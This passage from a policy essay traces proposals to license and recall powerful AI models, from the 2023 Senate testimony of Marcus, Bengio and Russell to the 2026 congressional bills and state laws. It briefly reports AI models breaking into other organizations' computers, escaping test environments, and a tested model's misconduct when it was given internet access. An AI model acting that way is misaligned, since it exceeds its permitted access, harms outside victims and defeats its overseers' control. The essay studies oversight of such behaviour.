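*Loper Bright* matters less for individual recalls. Whether a model broke into a computer is a question of fact, and courts still generally accept an agency's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them. But ordinary federal rule-making can take more than a year, because an agency usually has to publish a draft and consider public comments. Russell's agency might therefore be faster than Congress and still fall behind the companies.

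### Staff, capture and lawsuits

Blumenthal warned that company scientists would "run circles" around a new agency that lacked money and scientific expertise. He said one could think of five failures for every success in government regulation. His examples of troubled agencies included the FDA and the IAEA, the models for Marcus's and Bengio's proposals.

Russell did not think any agency could match the companies' resources. He told the senators that about $10 billion a month was going into AGI startups, roughly ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research across the sciences. His written statement has a lower figure, $20 billion for eight organizations in the first three months of 2023, or about $6.7 billion a month. The NSF's budget was just under $10 billion for the year, so private investment per month was about eight or twelve times as large, depending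 on which of his figures is used. Russell concluded that the government should get companies to spend their own money on safety, and he expected recall to make them do so.

A regulator can inspect companies without outspending them, but it needs people who understand their work. The FDA gets part of its budget from drug company fees, and an AI agency could charge license fees. Britain's institute had enough expertise to test Mythos 5 and detect its misconduct. But it had also given the model internet access, which let the model affect real people. The institute has since stopped giving such access. Because a regulator's own tests can do harm, a law should cover them too.

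Marcus shared Hawley's fear of regulatory capture. In *Controlling AI*, he worried that governments would protect the leading companies and do too little for everyone else. He had been troubled that scientists were scarcely mentioned when Vice President Kamala Harris met technology executives. He believed Altman was at least partly sincere in asking for regulation, but thought this hardly mattered because Microsoft could make its own decisions. He wanted governments to include scientists, ethicists and representatives of civil society when writing the rules.

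Outsiders also need access to evidence. Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate the four break-ins, read transcripts from outside the period when they happened, and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks, and both sides must consent to any extension. A public agency with investigative powers would not need the company's consent.

Hawley wanted his private right of action to allow class actions by people harmed by, for example, false medical or election information. Marcus doubted that lawsuits could deal with wholesale misinformation, because someone might produce billions of false items and it would be unclear which laws applied. By July, Blumenthal saw lawsuits as a check on a captured agency, and the witnesses nodded when he asked for their support.

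The 2026 break-ins fit Hawley's approach better, because the victims were identifiable organizations and Anthropic notified them. Without that notice, they might never have known whom to sue, so private lawsuits need a reporting duty as much as recall does. Lawsuits would be of little use after a catastrophic loss of control, when compensation might be impossible.

### International bodies

Durbin pointed out that an American agency could not control a developer abroad. Bengio wanted domestic regulators to enforce global minimum standards, and trade barriers to put pressure on countries that refused those standards. Russell thought an international coordinating body was essential. He mentioned the IAEA and the UN agencies for aviation and shipping as possible models but did not choose one.

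The choice of which international agency to use as a model affects who enforces the rules. The IAEA sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards that national authorities apply, and the United States restricts airlines from countries whose authorities fall short. Bengio named the IAEA as his model, but his plan for domestic enforcement backed by trade barriers is closer to the aviation system.

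Bengio wanted China to join the agreement on safety rules, but he would keep some research on defenses against rogue AI among trusted allies, perhaps starting with the G7. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee that several countries should take part in this research in case one of their governments stopped being democratic.

### Computers that refuse unsafe software

Russell proposed that computers run only signed or provably safe programs, so the hardware would handle part of the enforcement. Someone trying to avoid the check by making their own advanced chips would have to spend tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

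His preferred method was proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula described in 1997. A programmer supplies a program with a mathematical proof that it obeys a stated rule, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. This is practical because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one.

The simpler signature check could also help recall open-weight models, although Russell did not make that connection. If Pocket proved dangerous, the agency could cancel its signature, and machines that checked for cancellations would stop running it. The check would have to cover the model's parameters as well as the program that runs them, because otherwise someone could use an approved program to run a recalled model.

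Older computers would still run Pocket without any check. Russell suggested that software companies speed up the switch to new machines by releasing new versions of their products that work only on them. The largest models need powerful, recent chips, so the check could apply to them sooner than to a small model like Pocket.

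## What Congress has done since 2023 and what the three have said about it

By December 5, 2026, Congress had passed no law requiring a license, or even an outside test, for a powerful AI model. Members had proposed several such bills, and the latest are closer to what the professors asked for than anything Congress considered in 2024 or 2025.

### From the 2023 framework to the bills of 2026

Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page framework for an American AI law in September 2023, about six weeks after the second hearing. Companies would need a license from an independent oversight body for sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and for models with high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a license, they would have to test their models before release, manage the risks and report harmful incidents. Hawley, who had doubted in May that an agency would work, accepted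 one in the framework, which also included the private right of action he had wanted.

The senators never turned the framework into a bill. In May 2024 a bipartisan group led by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, published a 20-page "roadmap" after closed-door meetings with more than 170 people. Fortune (2024) concluded that the senators had "punted" on regulation. A bill introduced later that year would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee the most advanced models, chips and rented computing power, but it lapsed within weeks.

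Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing program and could not release a model while out of compliance. The department would test models but not approve them, so the bill included pre-release review but no license. A year later, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

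In September 2026, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached the floor by September 17.

Three proposals led the debate by early December. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, revised her FRONTIER Act in November. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. The table adds the two Blumenthal-Hawley proposals.

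| Proposal | Approval before release | New regulator | Outside evaluation | Power to block or recall | Liability | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework (2023) | Yes, by license | Independent oversight body | Audits by that body | Through the license | Private right of action | States could share enforcement |
| Blumenthal-Hawley evaluation bill (2025) | No, but testing is compulsory | No, Energy Department program | Government tests | Ban on release outside the program | Daily fines | No override |
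| FRONTIER Act (revised 2026) | No | Yes, in the Commerce Department | Independent verifiers | Yes | Civil penalties in the July version | Stronger state laws survive |
| MONITOR Act (2026) | Yes, by license | Yes, in the Commerce Department | Independent verifiers | Yes | Hashim and colleagues describe none | Stronger state laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act (2026 draft) | Models must meet federal standards | Yes, in the Commerce Department | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes | Developers liable for models' unintended acts against others | Stronger state laws survive |

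The MONITOR Act comes closest to the 2023 testimony because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Marcus asked for such an approval process, and the bill would provide much of the licensing Bengio wanted, although he also wanted to license people with access to the most capable systems. Hashim and colleagues wrote that the bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration was already doing.

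The SAFE AI Act would do more about loss of control. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release, which addresses Bengio's concern about harm from unreleased models. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of development, which would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. The liability rule would help victims of incidents like the 2026 break-ins. Jacobs seems to have had those in mind when she complained about models that break out of test environments and hack other companies in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once.

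The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding bill, and its July version would regulate developers without licensing them. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on its capabilities and risks. Companies with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to register and pay for annual audits. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending would need continuous assessment by an independent verifier licensed by the government.

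Those thresholds would cover Ledger, the invented large model from earlier, and exempt Pocket, the small one with 100 million users. The regulator could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better algorithms made a dangerous model cheaper to train, as Altman had foreseen in 2023, Congress would have to lower the thresholds itself.

The verifiers would apply something like Marcus's test, whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks, but would consider only the risk of catastrophes. The bill defines these as single incidents with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. If such an incident were imminent, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 90 days, and could renew the order only after making a new finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order if the developer challenged it, whereas the recall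 Russell proposed would put the burden of proof on the developer.

These bills will lapse if the current Congress does not pass them before it ends on January 3, 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They will still need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a Senate filibuster, and President Trump can veto what they pass.

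In the meantime, the main federal arrangement is a voluntary accord on the safety of advanced models, which leading AI executives signed with Trump on September 29, 2026. The White House has since given developers until December 31 to hire outside auditors, but the accord gives no one legal power to refuse or revoke permission for a model.

### The fight over state laws

Some members of Congress tried to block state AI regulation even though Congress had not written its own rules. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Senate rules keep most non-budget matters out of such bills, so the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the moratorium as a condition for receiving federal broadband money, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* explains. On July 1 the full Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice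 Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

The state laws at stake were modest. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and it would have let the state sue them. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the state bills that followed focused more on transparency and less on liability. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both became law in 2025, require large developers to publish their safety plans.

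Preemption came back in 2026 as a condition of passing a federal law. In June, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the broader package the best federal framework for advanced AI yet proposed, but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good. The July version of the FRONTIER Act directly targeted the California and New York laws. A Senate draft in September would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

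By November Trahan had changed course. Her revised bill sets a federal minimum that states may exceed, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. The change could soon matter in California. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that advisers to Newsom had recommended giving the state the power to issue emergency shutdown orders. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, promised to work on it from January, so California could have something like Russell's recall before the federal government does.

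### Altman's change of position

Two years after asking for federal licensing, Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, for a hearing about competition with China. Fortune (2025) reported that he warned against rules that would slow American companies down. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* quotes an account in which he called it "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before release. When senators asked about the milder idea of having the National Institute of Standards and Technology set standards for AI, he said, "I don't think we need it", but conceded that it could help.

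The license Altman proposed in 2023 was meant for systems approaching AGI. That would make it consistent for him to oppose licensing the models of 2025, but not to reject vetting before release in general. The political climate had also changed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a federal government more worried about overregulation than before, and a developing consensus around published safety plans.

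Altman's position has since changed again. In September 2026 OpenAI pledged to slow its development and paused training of its most capable models. Around the start of December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for standards to keep people in control of AI. Standards can be voluntary, so their call falls short of the license Altman proposed in 2023.

### Marcus

In 2023 Marcus thought Altman was at least partly sincere, but he changed his mind before Altman returned to the Senate. In August 2024 he wrote in the Guardian that Altman had probably played him, the Senate and the American people.

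That September Marcus published *Taming Silicon Valley*, a book that repeats his call for an AI agency and adds demands on privacy, data rights and liability. After the November election, he told a Seattle audience that he still wanted an approval process like the FDA's, but he now put more emphasis on aviation as a model. He proposed a Federal AI Administration and an International Civil AI Organization, and said flying is safe because separate rules cover how companies design, test and maintain airplanes and how officials investigate accidents. GeekWire reported that he thought such laws unlikely in the near term "given the change in regime". Because he believed governments would act only when people got very upset, he suggested that consumers put pressure on them by boycotting generative AI made by irresponsible companies. This was a change from 2023, when he had mostly asked the government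 itself to act.

Marcus blamed Congress as well as the companies. In a 2024 podcast, according to IVN's *Gary Marcus on AI Regulation*, he said lawmakers had introduced too many self-serving bills and mostly failed to act, partly because they feared their donors.

On May 16, 2025, two years to the day after his testimony, Marcus wrote in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History* that Congress had passed no meaningful AI regulation and was trying to stop the states, "probably our last hope", from passing any. In 2023 he had worried about state laws differing from one another, but after two years without a federal law he preferred differing state laws to none. He thought Hawley had been sincere but that an administration hostile to regulation was drowning him out. He wrote that Altman had come back singing "an entirely different tune".

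In May 2026, Marcus and two co-authors argued in Fortune that the country had 1,200 AI bills and no good test for judging any of them. PulseAugur's *Gary Marcus slams White House AI policy as disorganized and weak*, an automated summary that should be read with some caution, reports that he called Trump's order on testing models before release weak and voluntary. He pointed to New York's subpoena of OpenAI as an example of a state filling the gap.

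### Bengio and Russell

Bengio and Russell have made several of their main statements together. In May 2024 they and 23 co-authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a paper in Science on managing extreme AI risks. They wrote that governments must be prepared to license the development of exceptionally capable future systems, and to halt it if worrying abilities appeared. They also wrote that developers should have to show that their plans keep risks at an acceptable level. The paper repeats the 2023 licensing proposal but limits it more clearly to future systems.

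Three months later Bengio and Russell joined Hinton and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig in a public letter supporting California's SB 1047. The bill did not require a license or a government agency's permission to train or release a model. The four cited this as evidence of the bill's light touch and called the bill the bare minimum for effective regulation. Their support shows that Bengio and Russell would accept much less than they had requested from the Senate, at least as a start, but not that they had stopped wanting more.

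Bengio also pursued the part of his 2023 plan that did not depend on Congress, which was to create publicly minded laboratories. In June 2025 he founded one, a nonprofit called LawZero, with about $30 million. It aims to build AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own, and that could help check the behavior of other systems. Its funding is tiny compared with what the companies spend, so it does not replace the public funding he wanted. He also supported New York's RAISE Act that year.

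Russell directed more of his criticism at governments in general. He leads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a scientific society that held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. An international AI summit followed there, and he criticized the participating governments for neglecting safety. A year later, at the next summit, in New Delhi, he told the news agency AFP that governments were failing in their duty by letting private companies gamble with everyone's lives.

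He was easier on the chief executives. He believed they would like to slow down but could not do it alone, because their investors would replace them. That could explain Altman's reversal whether or not he was sincere in 2023. A chief executive who wants rules for everyone may still oppose them if rivals seem likely to escape them. The belief also fits the recall proposal, since a rule that binds all companies would relieve each of the fear of falling behind.

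In October 2025 Bengio and Russell signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Russell said this was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. The statement extends the position he took in 2023, when he accepted that some products might never meet the criteria. But it also requires public support, a condition no licensing agency could satisfy by examining evidence.

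### The case against a licensing agency

In Washington, the most influential argument against licensing has been about competition with China. If American developers must wait for permission and Chinese developers do not, the United States could lose its lead and its influence over how other countries use AI. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The risk is real if reviews are slow, because a delay of a few months could use up much of a lead over foreign competitors.

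Marcus has answered that the absence of rules also helps China. He said in Seattle that nobody in government had decided whether Meta should publish its models, and that China was now using them. This is a good argument for reviewing open-weight models, but it does not justify delaying models that stay on a company's own servers. Writing about the race on his blog in July 2024, Bengio argued that a system nobody can control threatens the Chinese government as much as the American one, so both have a reason to agree on limits. He added that technical checks on chips could make an agreement verifiable. His argument is strongest for loss of control and weaker for ordinary military advantage, where each side may gain by moving first.

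Small firms are the other main concern. Vance told the same audience to ask whether safety rules that big companies request would protect the public or the companies. Obernolte and his co-sponsors also wanted to spare smaller firms federal red tape, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Marcus shares the suspicion of big companies but concludes instead that independent scientists must help write the rules. Bengio defended SB 1047 partly by pointing out that it covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. High thresholds answer most of the objection about small firms, but they miss systems like Pocket.

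The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more basic objection in their 2025 essay on AI as a "normal technology". They argued that restricting who may build powerful AI concentrates it in a few companies and leaves everyone dependent on those companies' safeguards. They would rather make society resilient to misuse of AI from any source, through better computer security and stronger defenses against disease. Much of that is worth doing with or without licensing, and it would help against AI from developers abroad whom no American agency can reach. But resilience depends on people still being able to respond after something goes wrong. Bengio argues for acting before release because people might not be able to respond after a loss of control.
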